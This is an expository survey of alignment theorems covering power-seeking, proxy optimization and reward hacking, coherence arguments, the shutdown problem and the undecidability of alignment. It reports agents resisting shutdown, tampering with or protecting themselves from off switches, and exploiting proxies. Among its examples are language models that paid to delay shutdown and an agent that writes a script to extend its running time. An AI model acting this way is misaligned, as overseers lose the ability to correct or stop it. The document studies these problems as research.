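Researchers have dropped optimal behaviour, Markov decision processes and reward functions from these theorems, but they have not found a way to drop symmetry, the assumption that a high score could as easily have belonged to one outcome as to another. Krakovna and Kramar confine symmetry to goals that fit the training data, and Tarsney builds it into his definition of a random agent. Under this assumption, more outcomes on one side of a choice mean that more goals favour that side. The coloured lights show that the number of outcomes implies nothing without it. Omohundro and Bostrom never had to state this premise, because "a wide range of goals" sounds like an observation about goals, though it is partly a decision about how to count them.

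Formalizing the informal claim showed that it applies more broadly than its defenders had supposed, even to clumsy or random decision-makers, but that it is a weaker prediction about real systems. For example, counting possible goals would not have predicted that a single instruction to comply could almost entirely stop two language models from bypassing a shutdown script.

Tarsney answers that the precise odds hardly matter, because even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be more than enough reason to worry. That is true, but symmetry alone assigns 50 per cent to each of two evenly matched options, without using any information about how the agent was trained.

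The argument about Russell's coffee robot doesn't rely on symmetry, because we know the robot's goal. Counting goals is useful only when we don't know what an agent wants. In that case, the prediction depends on how training produces goals, and none of these theorems describes that process in any detail.

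## Finding thresholds: when optimizing a proxy goes badly wrong

The theorems about power-seeking concern agents whose goals nobody knows. Developers more often have an agent whose goal they chose as a measurable proxy for what they want. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth describes an academic department that judges its research by counting publications. At first, both the count and the research improve. Later, the staff flood journals with variations on the same paper, and the count keeps rising while the research gets worse.

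The economist Charles Goodhart described this kind of failure in monetary policy in 1975. The usual wording of Goodhart's law is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In 2009, Eliezer Yudkowsky made the stronger claim that human value is *fragile*. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) summarizes this as the claim that optimizing the world for a slightly altered version of an accurate description of human values will produce a world with little value by the original standard. Neither Goodhart's law nor Yudkowsky's claim specifies how large the error must be, or how much optimization it takes, before things go wrong. Researchers have tried to supply these thresholds in four formalizations.

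### Leaving something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes that people value. On a video site, these might be advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. More of each is better, but resources are limited. A robot optimizes a proxy that covers only some of the attributes.

The first theorem is that if the optimization converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the robot could reduce one of those attributes further and use the freed resources to raise the proxy.

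How much harm this does depends on how low the missing attribute can go. In one of Neth's examples, the world has happiness x and beauty y, its true value is x + y, and resources limit 2^x + 2^y to 20. Neither attribute can fall below 0. The best world has 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. A robot that maximizes happiness alone produces 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. This lowers the total if the world started with 3 of each, but raises it if the world started with 2. If beauty could fall to −10, the robot would gain only another 0.07 of happiness, and the total would drop to −5.68.

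Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives two conditions under which optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually drives true value below any given level. The first is that some attribute missing from the proxy can fall far enough. The second is that moving far enough in any direction either exceeds the available resources or makes the world bad. The second condition fails if the proxy is beauty, and a unit of beauty is worth twice as much as a unit of happiness but takes the same resources. The robot then keeps trading happiness for beauty, and true value keeps rising.

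This second condition already contains much of the conclusion. In one NeurIPS reviewer's rough summary of the theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), an optimal agent will do arbitrarily badly if some part of the space is arbitrarily bad. The summary is a little unfair because it omits the first condition, that the trades must eventually become bad, and the finding that no choice of attributes avoids the problem except including them all.

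Neth mainly objects to the first condition, which excludes any utility function with a lower bound. If the worst imaginable world scores 0, the theorem doesn't apply, although a robot that maximized happiness would still sacrifice beauty. Neth proposes replacing the condition with *Actual Balance*, which requires that some attribute missing from the proxy is above its minimum today, and that every feasible world where that attribute is at its minimum is worse than today's. This holds if the world starts with 3 of each attribute, because the best world without beauty is worth 4.25 and today's is worth 6, but it fails if the world starts with 2 of each.

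Harm follows in one step from Actual Balance and the first theorem, so this version comes close to assuming its conclusion. But it lets people discuss the threshold without a numerical scale of value. The academic department can ask whether its research would be worse than it is now if none of its papers had any significance, no matter how many it published.

Neth also points out that the model covers only proxies that leave attributes out. A proxy might instead include every attribute but weigh them wrongly, or measure something that merely correlates with value. In Neth's example, a proxy that counts happiness double lowers the total only from 6.64 to 6.47. Cross and colleagues proved that wrong weights can still do great damage. For any feasible world in which no attribute can rise without another falling, optimizing some proxy that rewards every attribute will lead to that world. Their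 restaurant robot, trained to increase both meals served and customer satisfaction, might serve as many meals as possible and satisfy nobody. In Neth's example, though, beauty falls to 0 only if the proxy weighs happiness at least 19 times as heavily as beauty.

### Safe substitutes

A developer might look for a proxy that is simpler than the true reward but never contradicts it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two reward functions *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and *unhackable* otherwise.

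In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. If the proxy also counts the bedroom, it is unhackable, because it never ranks a worse set of rooms above a better one.

Ignoring differences in value has a threshold too. Suppose the attic is worth 1 and the bedroom 1.5, but the proxy counts every room as 1. The proxy is unhackable if the kitchen is worth 2. If the kitchen is worth 3, it is worth more than the attic and bedroom together (2.5), but the proxy ranks those two rooms higher.

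These examples assume that the robot never acts at random. If it can, the proxy that ignores the kitchen can fail even when every room is worth 1. Cleaning the attic with probability 0.9 each day, and nothing otherwise, averages 0.9 a day on both the proxy and the true reward. Cleaning the kitchen every day averages 0 on the proxy but 1 on the true reward. The proxy now ranks these two policies in the wrong order, although neither reward function has changed.

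Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all policies, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. The attic example shows why. When two policies tie on the true reward but not on the proxy, a small random change can make the one with the higher proxy score slightly worse on the true reward while its proxy score remains higher.

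For any finite list of policies in which at least two behave differently, some proxy is unhackable without being constant or equivalent to the true reward. Restricting attention to policies that score almost as high as possible on the proxy isn't enough, because it still leaves room for small random changes to a policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its corrected proxy is unhackable on a list of two policies, the proxy's optimal policy and a reference policy. That guarantee doesn't cover the policies an agent passes through during training.

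The theorem shows a point that is easy to miss: whether a proxy is safe depends on the set of policies. The result is less alarming than it sounds, because the definition of hackability counts any loss, however small. For example, choosing the attic nine days in ten over the kitchen every day loses a tenth of a room per day. A proxy that is always within 0.01 of the true reward is nearly harmless to optimize, but it is usually still hackable under this definition.

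Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, because it also counts valuable behaviour that the proxy scores poorly, even when that behaviour is unlikely to arise. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. They add that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked.

### The tail of the error

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. It defines a response's proxy score as U = V + X, where V is the response's true value and X is the error. The error has a *heavy tail* if the chance that it exceeds x falls more slowly than every exponential function of x. Otherwise it has a *light tail*, as a bell curve does.

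Suppose V follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and X is independent of V with mean 0 and variance 3. If the error also follows a bell curve, a response with proxy score u has an average true value of u/4, because V contributes one of the four units of variance. Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom has the same variance as this error but a heavy tail. Using it for the error instead changes the result completely:

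| Proxy score | Average true value, light-tailed error | Average true value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 5.00 | 0.20 |

With heavy-tailed error, selecting for a score of about 3 works well. At higher scores, true value falls back towards 0, the average for an unselected response. A score of 20 requires either an extremely large error or an extremely good response, and the error is much more likely.

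The usual penalty for moving a chatbot away from its original behaviour uses *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is zero when the new and old probabilities are the same. Kwa and colleagues proved that this penalty may not help when the proxy score has a heavy tail. Suppose the original chatbot's responses score above t with probability 1/t³. Training could make it give responses that score above 1,000 one time in a hundred, which would raise the average score by at least 10 with a KL divergence of about 0.15. Giving responses that score above a million one time in 100,000 would also raise the average by at least 10, with a divergence of only 0.0003. If the tail were light, with a probability of e^−t of scoring above t, either change would require a divergence of about 10.

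If the score has a heavy tail, a chatbot can reach any average score while its behavior hardly changes. If true value has a light tail, its average hardly changes either. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although the optimization merely fails to improve true value. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, by contrast, true value can fall without limit.

The good result for light tails needs a further premise, that the error is independent of the true value. Suppose the proxy is exactly right about very good and very bad responses, but makes bell-curve errors with variance 4 on mediocre ones, whose true value lies between −1 and 1. Nearly all the highest scores then belong to overrated mediocre responses. However high the threshold for selection, the average true value never rises above 1. (Kwa and colleagues, who give this example, put the limit at 0, but the calculation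 gives 1. Either way, true value stops growing.)

### One misjudged state

Cross and colleagues studied an agent that agrees with people about nearly everything. They call a proxy catastrophic if it leads any sufficiently powerful optimizer to the worst state. Their simplest theorem covers a finite number of states, each of which people value between 0 and 1. If people rate no state a perfect 1, a proxy that misjudges only one state can be catastrophic.

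In the railway example, an agent controls two switches as two trains approach. People prefer both trains to go straight. If either train turns, it causes a delay, and if both turn, they crash.

| Switches | Value to people | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the second turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only the first turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

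The agent is right about three configurations out of four but still chooses the crash. The general proof likewise gives the worst state a value of 1 and leaves the others unchanged. If people gave the best configuration a perfect 1, a catastrophic proxy would need two errors, undervaluing that configuration and overvaluing the crash. With ten switches there are 1,024 configurations, so an error rate of 0.1 per cent allows a catastrophic proxy. In a continuous version, any limit on the error rate above zero allows one, because the proxy can have a very thin spike at the worst point.

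The proof does little more than restate the set-up, since a test that permits one error of any kind permits the worst one. But the example shows why a guarantee has to limit the largest error rather than the average one.

As with the theorems based on counting goals, showing that a bad case exists does not show that it is likely. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that their spiked proxy is not particularly natural. Estimating a probability requires an assumption about the errors that training leaves. Suppose the agent misjudges one railway configuration, chosen at random, and assigns it a random value between 0 and 1. The agent crashes the trains only if the misjudged configuration is the crash and its value is above 0.9, which has a probability of 2.5 per cent. If the training data contained no crashes, the agent might be certain to misjudge the crash, which would raise the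 probability to 10 per cent.

Optimization can make rare errors likely to affect an agent's choice. Suppose training misjudges 10 of the 1,024 configurations, about 1 per cent, in this random way, and the best configuration, worth 0.9, is not among them. About 65 per cent of the time, at least one misjudged configuration is assigned a value above 0.9, so the agent would choose a misjudged configuration, though not necessarily a crash.

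*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) puts a probability distribution on what people value. It proves a lower bound on how many bits of information about the true reward a proxy must carry to be safe for a very capable agent to optimize. The bound is the product of two factors, which are roughly the information needed to identify one safe outcome and the number of alternatives needed in case that outcome is unattainable.

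Suppose an average value of 0.5 counts as safe, optimizing an unrelated reward would achieve about 0.01, and any given outcome has at most a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The bound is then 2.3 million bits, or about 300 kilobytes, which is easy to supply. Marklund and colleagues expect millions or billions of terabytes, because they think identifying a single safe outcome might take terabytes. The theorem is consistent with both figures, and nobody has measured the quantities needed to decide between them.

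It also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. A second version allows such inferences within known groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups. Real values are more regular than this. For example, someone who knows that one train crash is bad can infer that a crash on another line is bad too.

Marklund and colleagues also prove that, under a mild condition, optimizing some proxy weakly enough is better than not optimizing at all, however few bits the developer can supply. The heavy-tailed column in the table of proxy scores shows the same pattern, with the best results at a score of about 3.

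### Evidence from reward models

Experiments leave little doubt that over-optimization happens. Skalse and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which Alexander Pan and others built imperfect proxies for nine settings and found reward hacking in five. In some experiments, the true reward rises along with the proxy and then suddenly collapses. Leo Gao and colleagues reported in 2023 that optimizing language models against small reward models eventually made the language models worse by the true standard.

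The available measurements do not support heavy tails as an explanation for this. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. Both models scored random text, and the larger one also scored 16,000 chatbot responses. The scores looked light-tailed in two of the three tests, but the result was ambiguous when the larger model scored 30,000 random sequences.

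They also searched for text with unusually high scores. A chatbot that used the best text they found 1 per cent of the time would raise its average score by less than 0.03, with a KL divergence of about 13. A heavy tail would allow a much larger increase relative to the divergence.

If errors were light-tailed and independent of true value, the over-optimization that Gao observed should not occur. Kwa and colleagues think independence is the assumption most likely to fail, because text that exploits a reward model's errors may also be bad text. They also allow that a stronger search might find heavy tails, or that the OpenAI reward models Gao's team used had heavier tails than the open ones. Their tests measured the tail of the whole score, not of the error alone. The two models they tested are small by 2026 standards, so the results may not hold for the reward models developers use now.

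In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that developers cannot know the tail of the error, because that would require a mathematical description of what people want. They conclude that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, so developers need a principled limit on optimization. They are right that samples provide little warning, since thirty thousand responses reveal almost nothing about a one-in-a-billion error that a strong optimizer might find. But not knowing the tail is not evidence that it is heavy, so it does not support their claim that active harm from further optimization is a plausible default.

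Developers can also learn about the proxy's error without a formula for human values. They can ask people to carefully rate a sample of the highest-scoring responses, then check whether those ratings keep rising with the proxy score. If the ratings level off or fall, the proxy has stopped being useful at that level of optimization, whether the error is heavy-tailed or depends on quality.

The theorems of Kwa and colleagues are the most useful of the four formalizations to a developer, because a developer can look for each of the two causes they identify. The theorems also suggest capping the reward, since a capped reward cannot have a heavy tail. But a cap can cause other errors. For example, a stock-trading agent with a capped reward would have no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

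Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model gives developers a reason to monitor what the proxy leaves out. They proved that a robot could reach the best possible world if people kept changing its proxy to cover whichever attributes currently mattered most and least, and the robot held all other attributes constant. Neth replies that this requires measuring the attributes that were too hard to measure in the first place. Neth more modestly proposes stopping optimization when things get worse. This requires knowing only the direction of change, but even that can be hard to observe if the harm is delayed.

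Nearly every practical proxy is hackable over the full set of policies, so Skalse's theorem gives a developer almost nothing to measure. Cross's theorem identifies the right quantity, the largest error, but a developer would have to check every state to measure it.

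## Coherence theorems and the shutdown problem

The theorems about proxies assume an agent that maximizes a score. A more ambitious argument is that any sufficiently capable agent will behave this way, even if no one gave it a score, because an agent that doesn't can be tricked out of things it values. Steve Omohundro made a version of this argument in 2007, and Eliezer Yudkowsky developed it in Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. The conclusion, when stated loosely, is consistent with any behaviour. But the same mathematics later helped researchers design agents that might accept being switched off.

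### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern studied preferences over lotteries, which give each possible outcome some probability. Their theorem uses four axioms:

- *Completeness*: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
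- *Independence*: an agent that prefers X to Y still prefers X when both lotteries are mixed in the same proportion with some third lottery Z.
- *Continuity*: if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four if and only if some utility function makes it always prefer the lottery with the higher expected utility.

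The theorem shows where utilities such as 1 for coffee, 0.6 for tea and 0 for no drink come from. Tea gets 0.6 if someone is indifferent between it and a 60 per cent chance of coffee. The three numbers then determine all her choices between lotteries over these outcomes. For example, she will choose tea over a coin toss for coffee. *Representation Theorems in Alignment* (2026) considers this the interesting part of the theorem, since one number per outcome encodes preferences over uncountably many lotteries.

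The theorem doesn't mention exploitation. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) reconstructs the argument connecting the two. The first premise is that a series of trades can lead any agent that violates an axiom to a guaranteed loss. The second is that advanced AI will not be exploitable in this way. Together they imply that advanced AI will behave as if it maximizes expected utility. Bales adds a third premise, that knowing this would help people predict what the AI will do.

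### A money pump

Suppose an agent prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry, and a cherry to an apple, and will pay a penny each time it can swap its fruit for one it prefers. It starts with an apple.

1. It pays a penny to swap the apple for a cherry.
2. It pays a penny to swap the cherry for a banana.
3. It pays a penny to swap the banana for an apple.

The agent has its apple back and is three pence poorer. A trader can repeat this until the agent runs out of money, which is why philosophers call it a *money pump*.

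An agent that knows all three offers in advance can avoid the loss. It foresees that if it accepts the second trade, it will also accept the third and end up with an apple. It prefers the cherry, so it stops after the first trade. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) therefore sets a higher standard, under which the agent must pay for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew which decisions it would face.

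Bales reports that philosophers have found money pumps against agents that violate completeness, transitivity or independence, but not against agents that violate continuity. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid a 10 per cent risk of some disaster, and still pay a penny when the risk is one in a billion or smaller. That is odd, but the agent gets a lower risk of disaster for its penny, so this is not a guaranteed loss.

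### Any behaviour maximizes something

Rohin Shah and others have objected that the conclusion of the argument is empty unless someone limits what counts as an outcome. The proof takes two lines:

1. Take any agent, and give a complete history of the world a utility of 1 if every action the agent takes in it is one that this agent would take in that situation, and 0 otherwise.
2. The agent's actual behaviour always produces a history with a utility of 1, which is the maximum, so the agent maximizes expected utility.

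The agent that pays for its own apple also maximizes a function of this kind. By that standard it has lost nothing, because it got exactly the history it valued. The claim that capable agents maximize some utility function therefore fails the second test for relabeling, since it rules out no behaviour that anyone thought possible. It also fails Bales's third premise, because it doesn't help with prediction.

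Defenders can reply by restricting the utility function. Wentworth's *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) considers only values that depend on the state of the world at some final time. Suppose a robot can reach both the office and a cupboard from either the kitchen or the corridor. If it ends the day in the office when it starts in the kitchen, but in the cupboard when it starts in the corridor, no utility function over final locations explains both choices unless the robot is indifferent between the two locations. Likewise, if the fruit trader cares only about the fruit and money it has at the end, its three trades are a mistake.

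Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies to Shah that coherence arguments still imply pressure on agents to pursue goals. But the axioms don't restrict an agent's preferences to lasting outcomes. An agent can satisfy all four axioms while caring about its own conduct, for instance by giving a low utility to any history in which it tampers with its off switch. To predict that an agent will seek resources or resist shutdown, we need evidence that it cares mainly about lasting outcomes.

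### Escaping the pump

Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) disputes the first premise by challenging the completeness axiom. Someone might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it. If the dollar makes no difference, she has a *preferential gap*, and her preferences are incomplete.

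Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for people like this. We first offer such a person the egg and a dollar. If she turns this down, we offer her a choice between the album and the egg alone. Her preferences allow her to turn down the first offer, since she might get the album instead, and then to choose the egg. She ends up with only the egg when she could have had the dollar too.

Her preferences allow this but don't force it. She can avoid it by never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. So after refusing the egg and the dollar, she takes the album.

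Thornley also proves that the policy never requires her to act against her preferences, provided that she knows which offers are coming and her strict preferences are transitive. Suppose she turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. If Y is worse than X, the policy requires her to take Z. This goes against her preferences only if Z is worse than Y. But then, by transitivity, Z is also worse than X, so she would have foreseen that both later options were worse than X and taken X.

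Bales nevertheless suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds when the aim is to predict behaviour. This is partly right, because after refusing the first offer the agent behaves like someone who ranks the album above the egg. But if her first choice had been between the egg and the album, she might have taken the egg. No single utility function over the three prizes fits both choices, so we can't predict what she will do without knowing what she has already refused. Giving up completeness also affects the case for transitivity and independence, because Gustafsson's money pumps for those axioms assume that preferences are complete.

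### A button worth exactly as much as the task

Nate Soares and colleagues introduced the shutdown problem in 2015 as part of a broader goal they called *corrigibility*. In Thorstad's list of their requirements, a corrigible agent tolerates or helps with its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not deceive or manipulate them, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves their ability to correct it as it develops. Soares and colleagues looked for a utility function that would produce this behaviour but did not find one.

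Suppose the coffee robot values finishing its errand at 10, and the designer chooses how much it values being shut down by the button. The robot protects itself from the button if that value is below 10, and presses the button itself if it is above 10. At exactly 10 the robot is indifferent, but if it then finds better coffee beans and the errand becomes worth 11, it will protect itself from the button.

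Stuart Armstrong proposed a correction that constantly adjusts the value of shutdown to match the value of carrying on. According to *The shutdown problem*, Soares and colleagues found several ways the corrected agents still fall short. One weakness is that a robot that is always exactly indifferent to the button has no reason to spend even a second repairing it.

### Thornley's theorems

*The shutdown problem* asks which assumptions cause the trouble. Its first theorem concerns an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. The chances of a press might be 50, 10 and 90 per cent respectively. The theorem assumes that the agent:

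- has preferences between two lotteries that don't depend on what else is available;
- looks at least one step ahead;
- doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, apart from the consequences;
- is indifferent to shifts of probability between things it is indifferent between;
- has transitive preferences;
- wants a better chance of whatever it prefers.

Under these conditions, an agent that prefers to keep running always tries to prevent the button press, and one that prefers to shut down always tries to cause it. On its own, this result is close to relabeling, because preventing the press only moves 40 percentage points of probability from an outcome the agent likes less to one it likes more.

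The second theorem is more informative, because it shows how rarely a useful agent can be neutral about when it shuts down. Suppose a research agent can have a short or a long life and discover from 0 to 5 facts in either. Between lives of the same length, it prefers the one with more facts. If its preferences are complete, having no preference between two lives means being indifferent between them. Say it is indifferent between a short life with 3 facts and a long life with 2. By transitivity, it must prefer a long life with 3 facts to that short life, and that short life to a long life with 1. The agent can therefore be indifferent between each short life and at most one long life. Of the 36 pairs of one short and one long life, it must have a preference in at least 30.

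A third theorem shows that patient agents will make sacrifices to influence the button. Suppose an agent would give up one fact today to discover three more tomorrow, so it prefers discovering 5 facts today and 8 tomorrow to discovering 6 today and 5 tomorrow. If it also prefers 6 today and 5 tomorrow to discovering 6 today and then being shut down, it will give up a fact today to avoid that shutdown. Patience makes an agent more useful, but it also makes the agent willing to sacrifice more to influence the button.

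Like the proof of Arrow's theorem, these results show which assumptions we could drop to avoid their conclusions. An agent that never looks ahead would be useless. Training an agent to dislike tampering is more promising, but Thornley doubts that developers could tell whether the dislike was general and strong enough to hold in every situation. The remaining option is to drop the assumption that the agent's preferences are complete.

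Thorstad thinks Thornley gives too little attention to the dislike of tampering. An agent that respects people's wishes might be indifferent to tampering when nobody has asked it to shut down but object to it after a request, which is also evidence that carrying on would be harmful. Thorstad argues that developers would need to train a special aversion to tampering only if the agent were already inclined to cause a catastrophe and ignore people's objections. He draws a comparison with his dog, who doesn't always do what he wants, "but he will not eat me". Thornley's theorems can't settle the disagreement, because they describe what follows from an agent's preferences, not which preferences training produces.

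### Agents that don't care how long they run

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes training agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A trajectory is everything the agent does and everything that happens to it until it shuts down. The research agent would still prefer 5 facts to 4 in two lives of the same length, but it would have no preference between any short life and any long life. Only incomplete preferences allow this, because adding facts to one life would never make the agent prefer it to a life of a different length.

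With some further conditions, this implies *neutrality*, meaning the agent never gives anything up just to change how likely it is to shut down at one time rather than another. The main condition resembles the commonsense idea that someone who has no preference between the ice creams on a prize wheel won't bribe the seller to make one more likely.

Suppose an agent is summarizing a legal case and has a 65 per cent chance of early shutdown. Its summary will score 3 if shutdown comes early and 9 if it comes late. The agent can reduce the chance of early shutdown to 25 per cent by writing a script to manage the agent's running time, but the time this takes lowers the scores to 1 and 7. The average score still rises from 5.1 to 5.5, so an agent that maximizes its expected score writes the script. A neutral agent doesn't, because writing it lowers the score whether shutdown comes early or late.

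Such an agent picks at random between lives of different lengths, but Thornley argues that this wouldn't make it resist shutdown half the time, because a competent agent in the real world is never certain how long it will run. Every action leaves some chance of each length, so the agent faces choices like the one about the script, where neutrality determines the choice.

### Testing the proposal

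To train this behaviour, developers reduce the reward whenever the agent repeats a length it has already chosen often in the same series of runs. The agent can't see its earlier choices, so its best policy is to choose a length at random and then do as well as possible within that length. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, first tested this on very simple agents that collect coins on a grid.

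Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the tests to neural networks in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* and reported near-perfect neutrality in a language model. In October they found that the order of the options partly explained their language-model results, so they repeated those experiments with larger models and randomized orders.

On the grids, Cullen and colleagues measured how evenly agents chose between lengths, from 0 for always choosing the same length to 1 for an even split. Agents with the usual reward scored 0, and those with the new reward scored about 0.75. The agents with the new reward also collected a larger share of the coins available for the length they had chosen, 74 per cent compared with 64 to 67 per cent for the others.

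The four language models scored between 0.65 and 0.88 for evenness after the new training, compared with at most 0.06 after the usual kind. The harder test used problems like the one about the legal summary, which were not in the training data. This table shows how often the models paid to delay shutdown:

| Model | Usual reward | New reward | Usual reward, small gain | New reward, small gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
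| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

In the last two columns, delaying shutdown raised the expected score by only 0.25 to 0.6 points.

The changes went in the direction the theorem predicted. Training that only made the models more random would push the figures towards 50 per cent, but two of them fell below it. The models also still influenced their shutdown at least 95 per cent of the time when doing so improved their work without any drawback. But a neutral agent would score zero in every column, and most of these figures are far from zero. The theorem doesn't cover agents that only roughly satisfy its premises, so a developer can't use it to work out how much more training would be enough. These are also small models answering questions about imaginary shutdowns.

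### The price of neutrality

Thorstad objects that neutral agents perform worse. In the grid experiments, an agent can press a button that delays shutdown, which may let it collect more coins. A neutral agent presses it only half the time, however many coins it would gain. Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness does not count this loss because it compares each agent with the best possible result for the episode length it chose. They acknowledge that this is not usefulness in the ordinary sense.

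Thorstad compares the neutral agent to a man who decides not to pay his taxes because he would rather have the money whether or not he goes to jail. The man forgets that not paying makes jail more likely. A neutral agent ignores its influence on shutdown in the same way, but by design. The drawback is that it also won't take two seconds to move out of the way of a cleaner who is about to unplug it by mistake.

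A neutral agent might also build other agents that resist shutdown. Thornley replies that exact copies of a neutral agent would be neutral too, and that a neutral agent wouldn't use extra resources to build new agents in secret, so people would probably notice them.

### Ranking the objectives instead

Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* keeps preferences complete and changes what the agent cares about. His agent has five objectives, in strict order: defer to the human, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects, and do the task. The weights are so far apart that success at the task can't compensate for failing at any objective above it. Nayebi proves that this produces corrigible behaviour in a version of the off-switch game where each side has private information. Nayebi's agent doesn't meet the third condition on Thornley's list,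 because it cares about the switch for its own sake.

The choice of weights already builds in much of the conclusion. If the weights make a working switch worth more than any task, it follows almost immediately that the agent won't break the switch to finish a task. Nayebi's multi-step result adds more, showing that the chance of failure grows in proportion to the agent's errors in learning and planning, not exponentially.

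Uncertainty makes the ranking harder to maintain. Suppose a working switch is worth 10 to the agent, and the agent can gain 0.6 on its task by risking the switch. It will accept up to a 6 per cent chance of breaking the switch, or up to 0.06 per cent if the switch is worth 1,000. An absolute ranking would rule out every such risk, but it would violate continuity. If every action carried some tiny risk to the switch, an agent with that ranking would also never consider the task. Nayebi answers that his safety objectives test only the agent's next action and don't require it to forecast the distant future. This helps if the agent can be certain that its next action is safe.

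*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that safe agents need both incomplete preferences and absolute rankings. In its model, an agent's preferences about its task and its preferences about shutdown should not depend on each other.

Agents are probably easier to train with Thornley's method, because developers can measure exactly how long an agent runs. Nayebi's method requires them to measure deference, honesty and irreversibility, and an agent could exploit errors in any of those measurements. But Nayebi's agent has a reason to repair a broken shutdown switch, while Thornley's neutral agent would not give up any resources to repair one.

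## Theorems that are too general: the undecidability of alignment

A developer who has trained an agent to accept shutdown will want to check that the training worked. Ideally, a program would take the code of any AI system and always determine correctly whether the system is aligned. Several papers prove that no such program can exist. The same proof shows that no program can determine, for every other program, whether it will ever make a spelling mistake.

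### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run for ever. The *halting problem* is to decide, for any program and any input, which will happen. Turing proved that no program can do this in every case:

1. Suppose someone has written a program called Halts that always answers correctly.
2. Write a second program, Contrary, which reads the text of any program. It uses Halts to find out whether that program would finish if it received its own text as input, and then does the opposite. If the answer is "finishes", Contrary runs for ever. If the answer is "runs for ever", Contrary stops.
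3. Give Contrary its own text. Whatever Halts predicts, Contrary does the opposite, so Halts is wrong.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues compare Halts to a library catalogue that records whether each book will have a sequel (*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, 2025). An author can make the catalogue wrong by looking up her own book and doing the opposite of what is recorded.

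A question is *undecidable* if no program answers every case of it correctly. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; journal version 2021) proved that whether a program will harm people is undecidable. For any program T and input I, one can build a new program that runs T on I in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program harms people if and only if T halts on I, so a perfect harm checker would solve the halting problem.

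For example, let T search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. The new program is harmful only if Goldbach's conjecture, that no such number exists, is false. A perfect harm checker would therefore settle Goldbach's conjecture, along with every other conjecture that a search could refute.

*Rice's theorem*, from 1953, generalizes this. It states that every non-trivial property of a program's input-output behaviour is undecidable, where "non-trivial" means that some programs have the property and others lack it. The proof starts with a program S that differs on the property from a program that runs for ever on every input. We then build a new program that runs T on I and afterwards behaves like S. The new program behaves like S if T finishes, and runs for ever on every input if it doesn't, so anyone who could check the property could tell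 whether T finishes.

Two more papers apply Rice's theorem. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, uses it to argue that no program can decide which agents have artificial general intelligence, defined as good enough performance on a specified range of tasks. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, applies it to alignment, and then to whether a system's safety status will survive its next self-modification. The paper describes the second result as the theorem "applied one level up".

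### Swapping the property

We can test whether a proof uses anything about alignment by replacing alignment with something else. If the program that Alfonseca and colleagues built prints "recieve" instead of taking the harmful action, it makes a spelling mistake if and only if T finishes, and the rest of the proof stays the same. Melo and colleagues list "Does this program ever output the letter X?" as another undecidable question.

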